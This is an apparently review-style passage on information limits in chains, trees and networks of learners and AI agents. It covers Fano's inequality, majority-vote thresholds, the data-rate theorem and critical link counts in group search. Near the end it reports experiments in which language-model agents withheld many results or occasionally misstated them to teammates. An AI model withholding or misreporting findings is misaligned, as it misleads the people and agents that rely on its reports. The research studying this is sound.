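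A Bayesian receiver that knows how the channel works can do better than ignoring messages by treating each one as evidence about what the sender believed. If a message would be the same whatever the sender believed, the receiver keeps its own (1, 1, 1). *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) places a Bayesian learner at the end of a word-of-mouth chain in which each step may change or lose the report. If each of ten relays flips a yes-or-no report with probability 0.1, the report that arrives is correct only 55% of the time, and a receiver that knows this will treat it as weak evidence. Such a receiver cannot expect to lose by receiving a message, on average over the worlds it considers possible, because it can always disregard it. A message can still mislead it in a particular world, and the protection fails if the receiver overestimates how reliable the channel is.

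Even a few bits are useful if sender and receiver can also agree on a code that suits the task. A chain whose members each see one coin toss and pass on one of S possible messages is equivalent to a single learner with S memory states. Drakopoulos and colleagues point out this equivalence for chains that pass on a yes-or-no decision. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) surveys what such learners can achieve. When a learner with S memory states estimates a coin's bias, the lowest possible mean squared error falls roughly as 1/S.

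Three bits allow eight messages, which can represent the whole numbers k from 0 to 7. A learner who receives k and sees a head raises it by 1 with probability 1 − k/7. After a tail, it lowers k by 1 with probability k/7. In the long run, k has the same distribution as the number of heads in seven tosses. Each learner can therefore hold a belief as accurate as if it had seen seven tosses, although it has seen only one. With seven bits, the equivalent is 127 tosses. With one bit, k records only the latest toss, so each learner is no more accurate than one learning alone. Each additional bit roughly halves the squared error.

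This chain has a plateau, because a fixed number of bits can hold only a limited amount of evidence, however many learners contribute. It has no harmful region and no steep section. So the harm in the 2025 model looks like a result of receivers that trust messages too readily and a poorly suited channel, while the plateau is a more general feature of limited messages.

Prystawski and colleagues also point out that if the first few bits make matters worse, it is hard to explain how social learning evolved. They suggest that early social species already had enough capacity because they had learning abilities that evolved for other purposes. The evolution of social learning would also be easier to explain if receivers discounted poor messages or if individual learning were costly. In *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020), low-fidelity social learning evolves when individual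 learning is costly and infrequent. The 2025 model excludes this advantage because every learner gets its own roll without penalty.

### Choosing whom to learn from

In the main simulations learners pick their teachers at random. In a further variant, Prystawski and colleagues let them prefer teachers with accurate beliefs. The probability of learning from someone with belief α is

p(α) ∝ (share of the previous generation with belief α) × exp(score(α) / τ),

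where τ, the temperature, controls how strict the choice is. At τ = 1, one extra point of score makes a teacher 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. At τ = 0.25, it makes a teacher 55 times as likely.

When learners were selective enough, a rate of about 2 bits was enough for some progress over the generations. Intermediate rates produced faster learning than high ones, although the chains often plateaued after a few generations. The researchers attribute this to the channel, which tends to make beliefs more confident. The next generation avoids confident beliefs that are wrong and copies those that are right, so the channel's errors work like random variation from which learners select the best.

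However, the figure of 2 bits does not count the information a learner gets from seeing scores, which show which of its potential teachers is closest to the true probabilities. Human learners also benefited when Thompson and colleagues showed them the previous generation's scores. People who can't see scores may struggle. Prystawski (2026), in *Discovering and (occasionally) transmitting abstract knowledge in a crafting game*, compared individuals who played for 40 rounds with chains of four people who played ten rounds each and passed on messages. The individuals made significantly more valuable items as they went on, but the chains did not, possibly because some messages were far more helpful than others.

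### A limit on what any chain can learn

Prystawski and colleagues add a theorem to their simulations. It extends Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe as the oldest and perhaps still the most versatile tool for proving impossibility results. Suppose that nature picks one of M possible worlds at random, with equal probability, and that V is the one it picks. Someone makes a guess V̂. Fano's inequality states that

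P(V̂ ≠ V) ≥ 1 − (I(V; V̂) + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 possible worlds, log₂ M is 10. A guess that carries 3 bits of information about the truth must therefore be wrong at least 60% of the time.

For a chain of T learners, let B_t be the belief with which learner t starts, X_t what it observes, and B_(t+1) the compressed belief that its successor receives. The theorem replaces I(V; V̂) with the smaller of two sums:

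- communication: Σ I(B_t, X_t; B_(t+1)), with t running from 1 to T
- evidence: I(V; B₁) + Σ I(V; X_t | B_t), with t running from 1 to T

Each term in the communication sum is the information that one message carries about its sender's starting belief and observation. The evidence sum measures information about the true world. Its first term, I(V; B₁), is the information in the first learner's prior, and each later term is the information that an observation adds to its observer's starting belief.

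When communication is good, the amount of evidence limits what a group can learn, because even a perfect channel cannot pass on what nobody has observed. A roll of a three-sided die has at most 1.58 bits of entropy. If every possible die is as noisy as one with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then 1.16 of those bits are due to chance, and a roll reveals at most 0.43 bits about which die it is. Twenty rolls reveal at most 8.6 bits.

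The communication sum matters when the channel is poor. If messages carry no information, the sum is zero and adding generations can't help. At any higher rate, the sum grows with the length of the chain, so it eventually stops limiting success. With 1,024 worlds and 3 bits per message, it limits the chance of success to 40% after one generation and 70% after two, and imposes no limit from the third generation on. Even at a tenth of a bit per message, the limit disappears after 90 generations.

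A chain doesn't really escape in this way, because the final guess depends only on the last message. Whatever earlier learners knew must pass through that message or be lost. A step in the paper's own proof, the data-processing inequality for four variables, gives a tighter limit. If R_T is the information that the last message carries about its sender's prior belief and observation, then

P(V̂ ≠ V) ≥ 1 − (R_T + 1) / log₂ M.

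If the last message carries 3 bits and there are 1,024 worlds, the guess is wrong at least 60% of the time, regardless of the number of generations. This limit is always at least as strong as the one from the communication sum, because R_T is one of the terms in that sum.

For this limit to hold, R_T must be calculated for the beliefs that the chain actually produces. The rates in the simulations are calculated for a sender who is equally likely to hold any of the 9,261 beliefs. After the first roll, only three beliefs are possible, so the first message carries at most 1.58 bits, even through a channel with a nominal rate of 10 bits. If learners pass on exact beliefs, 231 beliefs are possible after twenty rolls, and 7.9 bits are enough to identify one of them, compared with 13.2 bits for the full set. The 5, 6 or 7 bits at which the curve turns upwards are therefore nominal rates, and the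 messages in the chain may carry quite different amounts.

Neither version of the theorem predicts an abrupt gain. Under the limit set by the last message, the highest possible chance of success rises linearly with R_T, by 10 percentage points per bit when there are 1,024 worlds, and a chain's actual chance may be much lower. The theorem also counts only exactly correct guesses as successes, whereas the simulations reward beliefs for being close to the truth. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (Duchi and Wainwright, 2013) extends Fano's inequality to guesses within a chosen distance of the truth, which would suit the task better. But that would still be a limit on success, so the only evidence for a steep rise comes from the simulations.

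## When does theory predict a true threshold?

Chains that pass beliefs through a limited channel have a steep curve but no critical rate, and the same is true when losses compound over repeated handoffs. A fact that survives each handoff with probability f survives 20 of them with probability f²⁰, which is 12% for f = 0.90 and 36% for f = 0.95. This probability rises smoothly, with no threshold between the two values. Half of the knowledge is lost within about 7 handoffs at f = 0.90 and about 14 at f = 0.95, and a long enough chain loses everything unless f is exactly 1.

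Agents in a chain usually learn something new as well. If each agent adds g facts to what it inherits, its stock K stops growing when additions equal losses, so K = fK + g and

K = g / (1 − f).

With one new fact per agent, the stock levels off at 10 facts for f = 0.90, 20 for f = 0.95 and 100 for f = 0.99. This level rises very steeply near f = 1, but without a threshold. A chain whose notes leave out as much as their writers add may have reached this level. Slightly longer notes would then raise the level without causing unlimited growth.

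A threshold appears if agents discover more when they know more, because the stock of knowledge then multiplies by a constant factor in every round. If every 100 facts an agent inherits lead it to discover 8 more, the factor is 1.08 × f, which is 0.97 for f = 0.90 and 1.03 for f = 0.95. The threshold is where the factor equals 1, at f = 1/1.08, or about 0.93. So the same handoff losses can produce either a steep curve or a true threshold, depending on whether agents' discoveries increase with what they already know.

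### Chains, stars and trees of agents

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, published in January 2026, Bang Liu, Linglong Kong and Jian Pei apply this kind of reasoning to groups of AI agents. They ask when a group outperforms a single agent with the same total budget, and when adding agents lowers performance. In their model, three quantities limit a group.

The first is fidelity. If the receiver misreads a yes-or-no verdict of m tokens with probability ε(m), fidelity is γ(m) = 1 − 2ε(m), which is 1 for perfect messages and 0 for messages no better than a coin toss. Accuracy can also be measured relative to chance. A verdict with bias μ is right with probability (1 + μ)/2, and sending it multiplies its bias by γ.

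The second is ρ, the correlation between agents' errors. With probability ρ, all the agents that report to the same reader cast the same vote, right or wrong. Otherwise they err independently. The third is the size of an agent's context window. A window of W tokens holds at most W/m messages of m tokens each, so a window of 8,000 tokens holds 16 messages of 500 tokens or 80 messages of 100 tokens.

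If each agent in a chain passes the verdict to the next without adding evidence, L handoffs multiply the bias by γ^L, as in the f²⁰ calculation. With a 5% error rate per handoff, a verdict that starts out correct is still correct only 56% of the time after 20 handoffs. With a 2.5% error rate, it is correct 68% of the time.

In a star, all agents report directly to one reader. Each verdict crosses only one noisy link, but the reader's context window limits the number of agents. A tree avoids this limit by having agents report in groups of b to readers, who report in groups of b to further readers, and so on up to the root. With b = 5 and four levels, the root draws on 625 agents at the bottom, called leaves, but no reader receives more than five messages. Liu, Kong and Pei prove that a tree can never outperform a star that receives the same leaf messages, because condensing the messages on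 the way up can only lose information. A tree is therefore useful only when there are too many messages for one reader.

### Averaging has an error floor but no transition

Suppose first that the agents estimate a number and each reader averages the estimates it receives. Each leaf has a mean squared error of v₀, and each message adds noise with variance σ², which shrinks as messages get longer. The final errors are

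- chain: v₀ + Lσ²
- star with N leaves: v₀ × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N) + σ²/N
- tree: v′ = v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/b) + σ²/b at each level.

In the tree, each level shrinks the existing error v by a constant factor and adds a fixed amount of new noise. The error settles at σ² / ((b − 1)(1 − ρ)), regardless of the leaves' accuracy. With three independent reports per reader, this value is half the message noise. If the leaves' error is below this value, each extra level increases the error.

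Longer messages lower the error floor smoothly. There is no critical message length because noise only adds to the error here, so σ² does not affect the shrinking factor. That factor stays below 1 as long as ρ is below 1.

### Majority voting has a threshold

Voting on a yes-or-no question works differently, and the case with three independent reports shows why. If each report is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. In terms of bias, a majority vote turns u into (3u − u³)/2. Since the message has already reduced the bias from μ to γμ, each level of the tree changes it to

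μ′ = (3γμ − γ³μ³) / 2.

When μ is small, the cubic term hardly matters, and each level multiplies the bias by about 1.5γ, because voting multiplies it by 1.5 and misread messages reduce it by a factor of γ. The bias therefore grows from level to level only if γ exceeds 2/3, meaning that readers misread fewer than one message in six.

Liu, Kong and Pei define the corresponding factor for any odd number of reports b and any correlation ρ:

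α_ρ = γ(m) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × f_b′(0)), where f_b′(0) = b × C(b − 1, (b − 1)/2) / 2^(b−1).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and f_b′(0) is the factor by which b independent votes amplify a weak signal. This factor is 1.5 for three votes, 1.875 for five and about 2.19 for seven, so the critical fidelity falls from 0.67 to 0.53 and then 0.46. The researchers prove that if α_ρ is at most 1, accuracy tends to 50% as the tree gets deeper. If α_ρ is above 1, accuracy tends to the same higher level from any start that is better than chance.

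For three independent reports, setting μ′ equal to μ gives the level:

μ = √((3γ − 2) / γ³).

The next table shows the resulting accuracy. It also shows the accuracy of trees with 4 and 10 levels, calculated from the same equation, if each leaf is right 60% of the time.

| Fidelity γ | Messages misread | 4 levels (81 leaves) | 10 levels (59,049 leaves) | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 56.5% | 53.4% | 50% |
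| 0.66 | 17% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 50% |
| 0.68 | 16% | 60.5% | 61.4% | 67.8% |
| 0.70 | 15% | 61.8% | 64.8% | 77.0% |
| 0.80 | 10% | 69.5% | 88.1% | 94.2% |

In an unlimited tree, accuracy rises from 50% at γ = 0.66 to about 68% at 0.68 and 77% at 0.70. The rise is continuous, since values of γ just above the threshold of 2/3 give accuracies just above 50%. But the bias grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold, so the curve is infinitely steep at that point. The nut-cracking skill also had a threshold, at np = 1, but its share climbed at a finite rate. The curves differ because the effect that limits growth is proportional to the share of people who already have the skill in one case, and to the square of the bias in the vote. The square is much smaller when the bias is small, so the bias has to grow further before this effect stops it.

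Lengthening messages can move a tree across the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that ε(m) starts at 50% and halves with every 50 tokens. The critical length is then 79 tokens, and raising the limit from 77 tokens to 82 would increase the accuracy of a tree of unlimited depth from 50% to 67%.

Real trees have too few levels for the threshold to be visible. With four levels, accuracy rises by about one percentage point between γ = 0.66 and γ = 0.68. With ten levels, which need nearly 60,000 leaves, it rises by only about three points. Such trees also use their evidence poorly. At γ = 0.70, a single reader who could count all 81 verdicts in the four-level tree would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the tree. At 100 tokens per verdict, that reader would need a context window of only 8,100 tokens.

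Even when a tree amplifies bias, a single agent with the same computing budget may do better. Liu, Kong and Pei assume that a single agent's bias grows as its budget raised to a power β. Until a tree nears its ceiling, its bias grows as the number of leaves raised to the power s = log α_ρ / log b. The tree can overtake the single agent only if s exceeds β. If β is 0.3, a tree with three independent reports per reader needs a fidelity of about 0.93, far above the 0.67 at which amplification starts. Because s never exceeds 1/2, no majority tree in the model can overtake a single agent this way if β is 1/2 or more. The researchers also show that, for a fixed b, the best message length never falls as the budget rises. Longer messages leave fewer tokens for extra leaves, but they increase s, and the benefit of a larger s grows with the size of the tree.

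### How shared mistakes affect the threshold

The formula for α_ρ implies that correlated errors raise the threshold. With three reports, the critical fidelity rises from 0.67 at ρ = 0 to 0.71 at ρ = 0.2, and it approaches 1 as ρ does. This result depends on how Liu, Kong and Pei keep the mathematics manageable: they assume that groups at every level of the tree share errors to the same degree, afresh each time.

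Copies of one language model might instead share a blind spot across the entire tree. Suppose that all the leaves give the same answer with probability ρ = 0.2 and otherwise err independently, and that the readers above them only misread messages at random. The votes above the leaves amplify whatever most leaves believe, including a shared mistake. The critical fidelity stays at 2/3 for any ρ, and correlation lowers only the ceiling on accuracy. With γ = 0.70 and leaves that are right 55% of the time, accuracy in a deep tree would be about 72%. Under the published assumption it would be 50%, because α_ρ is 0.98. The average correlation between agents is therefore not enough to tell which side of the threshold a system is on.

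### Older results on noisy trees

The mathematics of this threshold is decades older than AI agents. *Broadcasting on trees and the Ising model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) studies a random bit that starts at the root of a tree and is copied along its branches. Each branch flips the bit with probability ε, and the task is to infer the original bit from the copies at a distant level. Mossel's *Survey: Information flow on trees* explains that this might be possible because the tree duplicates information, even though each branch loses some.

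Kesten and Stigum found the critical point in 1966, in a study of branching populations. As *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) recounts, it lies at bγ² = 1, where b is the number of branches at each level and γ is the fidelity of each link. For a single bit, this is the exact boundary between recovering some information about the root and recovering none. A rough calculation explains the formula. Each level multiplies the number of copies by b and weakens each copy's link to the root by a factor of γ, so the total signal grows by a factor of bγ. Random variation in the count grows only by √b. The signal therefore outgrows the noise when bγ exceeds √b, which is equivalent to bγ² > 1. With three branches, the critical fidelity is 0.58, which corresponds to an error rate of 21%.

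An observer could instead work upwards from the bottom, replacing each group of three with its majority value. This method gives the same equation as the tree of agents, so it requires γ > 2/3. *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) notes that the method's error rate also rises continuously to 50% as γ falls to the threshold. When each node has many branches, the method needs a fidelity about 25% higher than the Kesten–Stigum value.

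The gap between 0.58 and 0.67 matters for message bandwidth because whether a group is above or below a threshold can depend on what the intermediate steps preserve. At error rates between 17% and 21%, an observer who reduces each group to a verdict learns nothing about the root of a very deep tree, while one who counts all the copies at the bottom still learns something. Liu, Kong and Pei likewise expect that agents could avoid some of the limits in their model by reporting their confidence along with their verdicts.

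In the broadcasting problem, however, the errors occur on the way down, and the observer reads the copies perfectly. Agents make errors on the way up. This is closer to the problem of building a reliable computer from unreliable parts, which John von Neumann took on in the 1950s. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that circuits could do this because brains seemed to. His solution used gates that output the majority of three inputs.

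*Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) reports that von Neumann showed in 1956 that such circuits work if each gate fails less than 0.73% of the time. Hajek and Weller later found that the exact limit for tree-shaped circuits with three inputs per gate is one failure in six, which corresponds to γ = 2/3. For gates with two inputs, Unger proved that the limit is only about 8.9%. Majority gates are the best at preserving a single bit, as *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010) notes, so a cleverer way of combining three noisy one-bit messages would not help the agents.

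### What the simulations tested

Liu, Kong and Pei checked their threshold in synthetic simulations, without any language models. They set b to 5, γ to 0.6 and the leaves' bias to 0.05, and varied the correlation ρ from 0 to 0.8. The formula puts the critical correlation at about 0.24. Averages over 50,000 random trials closely matched the predicted curves, which confirms the algebra under the model's own assumptions. The change around the critical point was sharper with 30 levels than with 10, but a full tree with 30 levels would have about 10²¹ leaves, so no one could build it. The simulations did not vary fidelity or message length.

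The researchers cite a large experimental study of agent systems by Kim and colleagues (2025) as further support. In that study, groups gained little or did worse when a single agent was already strong, and agents sometimes spread one another's errors. The model can account for both findings, but so can explanations without a threshold.

A direct test would have to measure γ(m). Liu, Kong and Pei propose asking one language model to encode a known yes-or-no answer in at most m tokens and another to decode it. This test, taken literally, would probably put almost every system above the threshold, because one model can write "yes" in a single token and another can read it. With γ close to 1, voting amplifies for any ρ below 1. Fidelity could be much lower if the receiver has to infer a verdict from a compressed argument or a partial list of findings. The researchers intend γ to summarize how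 much usable information gets through, and do not claim that real messages are single bits. But it is unclear whether one number can describe messages on different subjects and at different levels of a tree.

### A threshold in bits

Control theory supplies a threshold stated directly in bits. Imagine an operator who has to keep a machine near a target position without seeing it. The machine's distance from the target, x, grows by a factor a at every step, and a small random disturbance z pushes it further off. A colleague who can see the machine sends one message per step, and the operator responds with a correction u:

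x′ = ax + z − u.

Suppose the operator knows x lies between −C and C. One bit, "left" or "right", halves that range. The operator then corrects as if x were in the middle of the remaining half, so after the machine has moved, its distance from the target is at most (a/2)C plus the largest possible disturbance, B. If a is below 2, repeating this keeps the distance within B/(1 − a/2). With B = 1, the limit is 4 for a = 1.5, 20 for a = 1.9 and 200 for a = 1.99. With a = 2, each message halves the uncertainty but the machine doubles it again, so the disturbances accumulate and the distance has no limit.

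With M possible messages instead of two, the same scheme achieves B/(1 − a/M). The next table gives the limit when the uncertainty doubles at every step and B is 1.

| Possible messages per step | Bits per step | Largest distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Unlimited |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.33 |

An operator can keep a quantity that grows by a factor of a at each step within bounds if and only if the messages the operator receives carry more than log₂ a bits per step. This is the data-rate theorem, which *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) traces to two earlier papers. If the quantity doubles at each step, the operator needs more than 1 bit per step. Going from 1 bit (two possible messages) to 1.58 bits (three) therefore changes the outcome from certain failure to success, and further bits bring rapidly diminishing returns. A colleague who alternates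 between two and three possible messages needs only 1.29 bits on average, because the uncertainty quadruples over two steps but the messages divide it by six. If several quantities grow independently, their minimum rates add up, and quantities that shrink by themselves require no bits.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that when the number of possible messages is the same at every step, the minimum needed is the whole-number part of a, plus one. Two messages are therefore enough for any a below 2, and exact doubling requires three. This was already known for disturbances with a fixed maximum, but rare large shocks are harder to handle because one of them can push the machine out of the range that the operator believes it is in. In the paper's solution, the colleague occasionally uses the single bit to report whether the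 machine is still within range. If it isn't, the operator waits while the colleague uses further bits to test larger and larger ranges until one contains the machine, and then normal steering resumes.

The theorem also helps explain why the chains of die-rolling learners had no critical rate. The probabilities they were estimating never changed, which corresponds to a = 1, so the minimum rate, log₂ 1, is zero. A minimum rate arises when the world moves away from what the receiver last knew, and moves faster the further it has gone. AI agents studying a fixed problem do not face this threshold, though agents controlling a runaway process might.

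For AI agents, the theorem would give a minimum, and the real requirement could be much higher. In the model, the colleague sees the machine's state exactly, the operator remembers every earlier message, and both follow an agreed code. A new agent that starts with only its predecessor's note has no such memory, so the note has to convey the current state as well as the latest change.

### Amplification against loss

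In each model with a threshold, one process multiplies a quantity every round and another divides it. The critical point is where the combined factor equals 1, so the quantity neither grows nor shrinks. In the model of skill learning, learners can copy a skill from several adults, but some attempts fail. In the voting model, votes amplify a weak signal and misread messages weaken it. In the control model, an unstable machine increases the operator's uncertainty and messages reduce it. A relay that adds nothing can lose the signal but not amplify it, so its only critical value is perfect fidelity. Averaging has no threshold because message noise doesn't affect the factor.

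A steady supply of new knowledge from outside removes the threshold. Suppose every reader in the three-report tree has a 1% chance of finding the right answer independently, for instance by running a test, and otherwise relies on the vote. At γ = 0.66, accuracy in a deep tree would be about 65% instead of 50%, and at γ = 0.68 it would be about 73% instead of 68%. The curve is still steep, but accuracy no longer falls to chance below the old threshold. Rediscovery had the same effect on the nut-cracking skill. AI agents that can check their own work have a steady source of new knowledge, so they are more likely to show a steep curve than a true threshold, unless the checks depend on what earlier agents passed on.

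Sending the same result to more agents can also cause amplification. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) estimates a critical number of links for groups of language-model agents.

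## Can more links between agents tip a group search into success?

A group can also communicate more by adding links between agents. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, published in September 2026, Wenwen Zheng, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues vary how many neighbours each agent reports its results to, but not how much a report can hold. They derive a critical communication degree, above which wrong ideas die out and below which they accumulate, and compare it with the behaviour of groups of 40 agents.

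### Branching against elimination

Suppose several agents are looking for the combination of settings that crashes a program. One agent starts with the candidate "cache off". In each round it tests some of its candidates, receives test results from its neighbours, and drops every candidate the results rule out. Each remaining candidate then branches into b more specific ones. With b = 2, "cache off" might become "cache off, logging on" and "cache off, debug mode on". Zheng and colleagues call each single assertion, such as "logging on", a literal.

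Wrong candidates branch just as right ones do, so with b = 2 their number doubles every round unless something removes them. Let m be the number of tests per agent per round, d the number of neighbours, and q the probability that one reported result eliminates a given wrong candidate. The candidate survives one neighbour's reports with probability 1 − mq, and all d neighbours' reports with probability (1 − mq)^d. The number of wrong candidates therefore changes in each round by the factor

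r = b(1 − mq)^d.

With b = 2, m = 1 and q = 0.1, r is 1.06 for six neighbours and 0.96 for seven. Over ten rounds, 100 wrong candidates grow to 184 with six neighbours and shrink to 64 with seven. As before, the result depends on whether amplification or loss is stronger, but here the group benefits when loss is stronger. The critical degree, the value of d at which r equals 1, is about 6.6 in this example. The formula leaves out the candidates that agents eliminate with their own tests, but these eliminations matter little as long as each agent holds many more candidates than it can test.

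In physics, an absorbing state is one that a system can enter but not leave. For example, an epidemic reaches an absorbing state when nobody is infected any more. In a group search, the absorbing state is the one in which no wrong candidates remain.

### Four kinds of search

How much a shared result rules out depends on the task. In a needle search, such as guessing a password, a wrong guess gives no information about the other guesses, and candidates do not branch. Communication can stop two agents from trying the same password, but the number of candidates does not grow, so Zheng and colleagues set the critical degree to zero.

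A chain search has C steps, each possible only after the previous one is complete. An example is following a trail of clues in which each clue gives the location of the next. If the group can complete one step per round, it succeeds when it has at least C rounds and fails otherwise, regardless of how many links connect its agents.

The other two kinds do have a critical degree. Because q changes as candidates become more specific, its value in round t needs a subscript, and the condition applies to the whole search:

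d_c = −(T − 1) ln b / Σ ln(1 − mq_t),

where T is the number of literals in the full answer and t runs from 1 to T − 1.

In a hierarchical search, each question depends on the previous answer, as when an engineer traces a fault to a subsystem, then to a circuit board, then to a chip. Ruling out one board gives no information about the chips on another, so a result helps only agents on the same branch, and q_t = b^(−t). With four branches at each step, q_t is 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/64. These values add up to only 1/3 even over unlimited rounds, while the number of wrong candidates quadruples at each step. Deeper searches therefore need more links. With m = 1, the critical degree is about 11 for a depth of four, 26 for eight and 41 for twelve. At a depth of twelve, a group of 40 agents would stay below the balance point even if every agent reported to all the others, because each would have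 only 39 neighbours.

In a factorizable search, literals can combine in any order, as in the example of the program settings. If a test rules out "logging on", every agent can drop every candidate that contains it. A candidate with t literals out of a pool of |L| contains a randomly chosen one with probability q_t = t/|L|. More specific candidates are easier to eliminate because they contain more assertions that might be wrong. When the q_t are small, the critical degree is roughly

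d_c ≈ 2|L| ln b / (mT),

so a deeper search needs fewer links. This holds only for a fixed pool, which limits the depth. Sixteen literals made up of eight questions with two possible answers each allow a depth of eight at most. If the pool has to grow in proportion to T, the two effects cancel and the critical degree stays the same.

### Why the prediction is 6.10 instead of 5.5

Two of the three experimental tasks have 16 literals, a branching factor of 2, one test per agent per round and a depth of 4. The rough formula gives 2 × 16 × 0.693 / 4, or about 5.5 links, but Zheng and colleagues compare their language models against a prediction of 6.10.

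The rough formula replaces ln(1 − mq) with −mq, which is inaccurate here because q rises to 3/16. The exact logarithms bring the result down to 5.1. Timing then pushes it up. An appendix explains that reports arrive one round late, so in the first round agents have no messages and communication eliminates nothing. The wrong candidates double three times, but the links thin them out only twice:

d_c = 3 ln 2 / −[ln(14/16) + ln(13/16)] ≈ 6.10.

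The paper does not print this sum, but the same rule also yields its prediction of 10.90 for the remaining task, which has 46 literals and a depth of 6. (The appendix lists only 44 literals for that task, and with 44 the prediction would be 10.4.)

### What 40 agents did

All three tasks were factorizable. In the first, a toy task, agents looked for a hidden set of assignments. In the second, they looked for the combination of inputs that triggers a fault in TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance module that researchers often use to test debugging methods. In the third, they had to work out which four of 16 possible force terms, such as friction or a periodic push, govern a moving object. Each agent began with eight candidates.

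Zheng and colleagues ran the groups with 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 neighbours per agent, on six random versions of each task. For each setting, they measured how fast the wrong candidates multiplied. They interpolated linearly between adjacent settings and took the critical degree to be the number of neighbours at which growth turned into decline.

Agents that followed fixed rules, sharing and applying every result, matched the theory closely over a range of task settings. Agreement was between 0.93 and 0.97 across the three tasks, where 1 is perfect. The largest discrepancy was in the physics task, where the measured critical degree was on average 17% higher than predicted.

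The language models chose their own tests and decided which candidates to drop. In one condition, the software sent every true result to all of an agent's neighbours. In another, agents with the same instruction to help the team chose whom to tell and what to report. The table gives the estimated critical degree in both conditions.

| Model | Toy, automatic | Toy, free | TCAS, automatic | TCAS, free | Physics, automatic | Physics, free |
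|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 6.10 | – | 10.90 | – | 6.10 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.55 | 12.82 | 12.79 | 17.69 | 8.77 | 13.94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.64 | 16.01 | 12.90 | 29.15 | 8.34 | 17.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.39 | 7.87 | 10.52 | 12.88 | 10.95 | 13.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.88 | 7.06 | 10.05 | 13.71 | 8.17 | 8.48 |

With automatic sharing, the estimates are within 13% of the theory's predictions in the toy task and within 19% for TCAS, but 34–80% above them in physics. The theory assumes that agents choose tests at random, and the experiments showed no clear case of capable models beating it by choosing cleverly. Agents tended to extend candidates with literals the group had already confirmed, which left earlier mistakes untested, and they often duplicated one another's tests.

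### Results that agents leave out

Free reporting, in which the prompt allowed agents to withhold or misstate results, raised the critical degree in every case, though for GPT-6 Luna the increases in the toy and physics tasks are too small to distinguish from chance. At most 1.2% of reports contained false outcomes, but agents withheld many results. Qwen3.5-9B disclosed 50% of its positive findings and 36% of its negative ones, while GPT-6 Luna disclosed 84% of both. Neighbours need negative findings to eliminate candidates. A third condition, in which agents pursued their own success instead of the team's, gave similar results.

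Much of the increase follows from arithmetic. If agents report only a share s of their refutations, each link carries about s times as many refutations, so the group needs about 1/s times as many links. For the toy task, dividing each model's automatic figure by the share of negative findings it disclosed gives 12.7, 18.4, 8.8 and 8.2, in the order of the table, compared with measured values of 12.8, 16.0, 7.9 and 7.1. The fit is rough, partly because the shares are averages over all three tasks.

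The effect of the number of links therefore depends on how much each one carries. By the same arithmetic, a group with 12 neighbours per agent in the toy task would reach the balance point when agents reported about half of their results. A tight enough limit on message length could therefore push a well-connected group below the critical value, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this. *SPICE* (2026) varies both quantities, but in a rather different setting, where 32 copies of a small language model train in parallel and send one another some of their parameters. When the total volume of communication was small, sending less to more peers worked better than sending more to fewer. The copies exchange numbers and have no candidates to rule out, so this result is at most a hint about agents that search.

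Other experiments have found language models withholding information when they had nothing to lose by sharing it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave groups of ten agents tasks that required information held by other agents, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, they had software make all the requests, so that agents only had to answer them. Groups of OpenAI's o3 then completed 15% of what perfect cooperation would have achieved, while groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 99%. When the software answered requests instead, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the rest of the job. All eight models in the study date from 2025, but the much newer GPT-6 Luna still left out about one result in six. Yadav and colleagues found that a small reward for sharing helped the models that withheld information.

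An extra link can also do harm if it carries false information, a case the theory of the critical degree excludes by assuming true reports. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, model errors that pass from agent to agent. If each link carries a fixed amount of communication, adding links helps an error spread, because every agent that adopts it exposes more neighbours. If each sender instead divides a fixed total among its links, the threshold for spreading does not depend, to a first approximation, on the number of links. In their small test with a language model, the error reached more agents in four of 12 tasks when each agent had four neighbours than when the agents formed a ring, and further links made no difference.

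### When agents test the same things

Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna at five levels of reasoning effort, and higher effort nearly always left the critical degree unchanged or raised it. More reasoning made the search less diverse, as agents converged on the same promising candidates. The average number of different literals they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 in the TCAS task and from 14.2 to 8.8 in the physics task. When several neighbours have run the same test, every report after the first is redundant.

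At higher reasoning effort, individual agents were at least as likely to complete the search, and in the physics task often more likely. They relied less on others to eliminate candidates because they chose better candidates themselves. The critical degree measures how much communication is needed to stop wrong candidates from multiplying, and a group can need more links by this measure and still solve more problems.

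Convergence also limits how much the arrangement of links can help. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) placed 16 agents on eight networks and had them search a map for the highest payoff. Every agent had three neighbours in all eight networks, but the average number of steps between two agents varied from 2.2 to 3.9. Without further instructions, the agents chose the exact centre of the map on 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, and the network made no significant difference to their payoffs. Adding one sentence telling them to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100. Shorter paths then helped too, but the best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points. Even with random starts, the agents ended up two or three squares apart on average, compared with ten for people in an earlier experiment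 of the same design.

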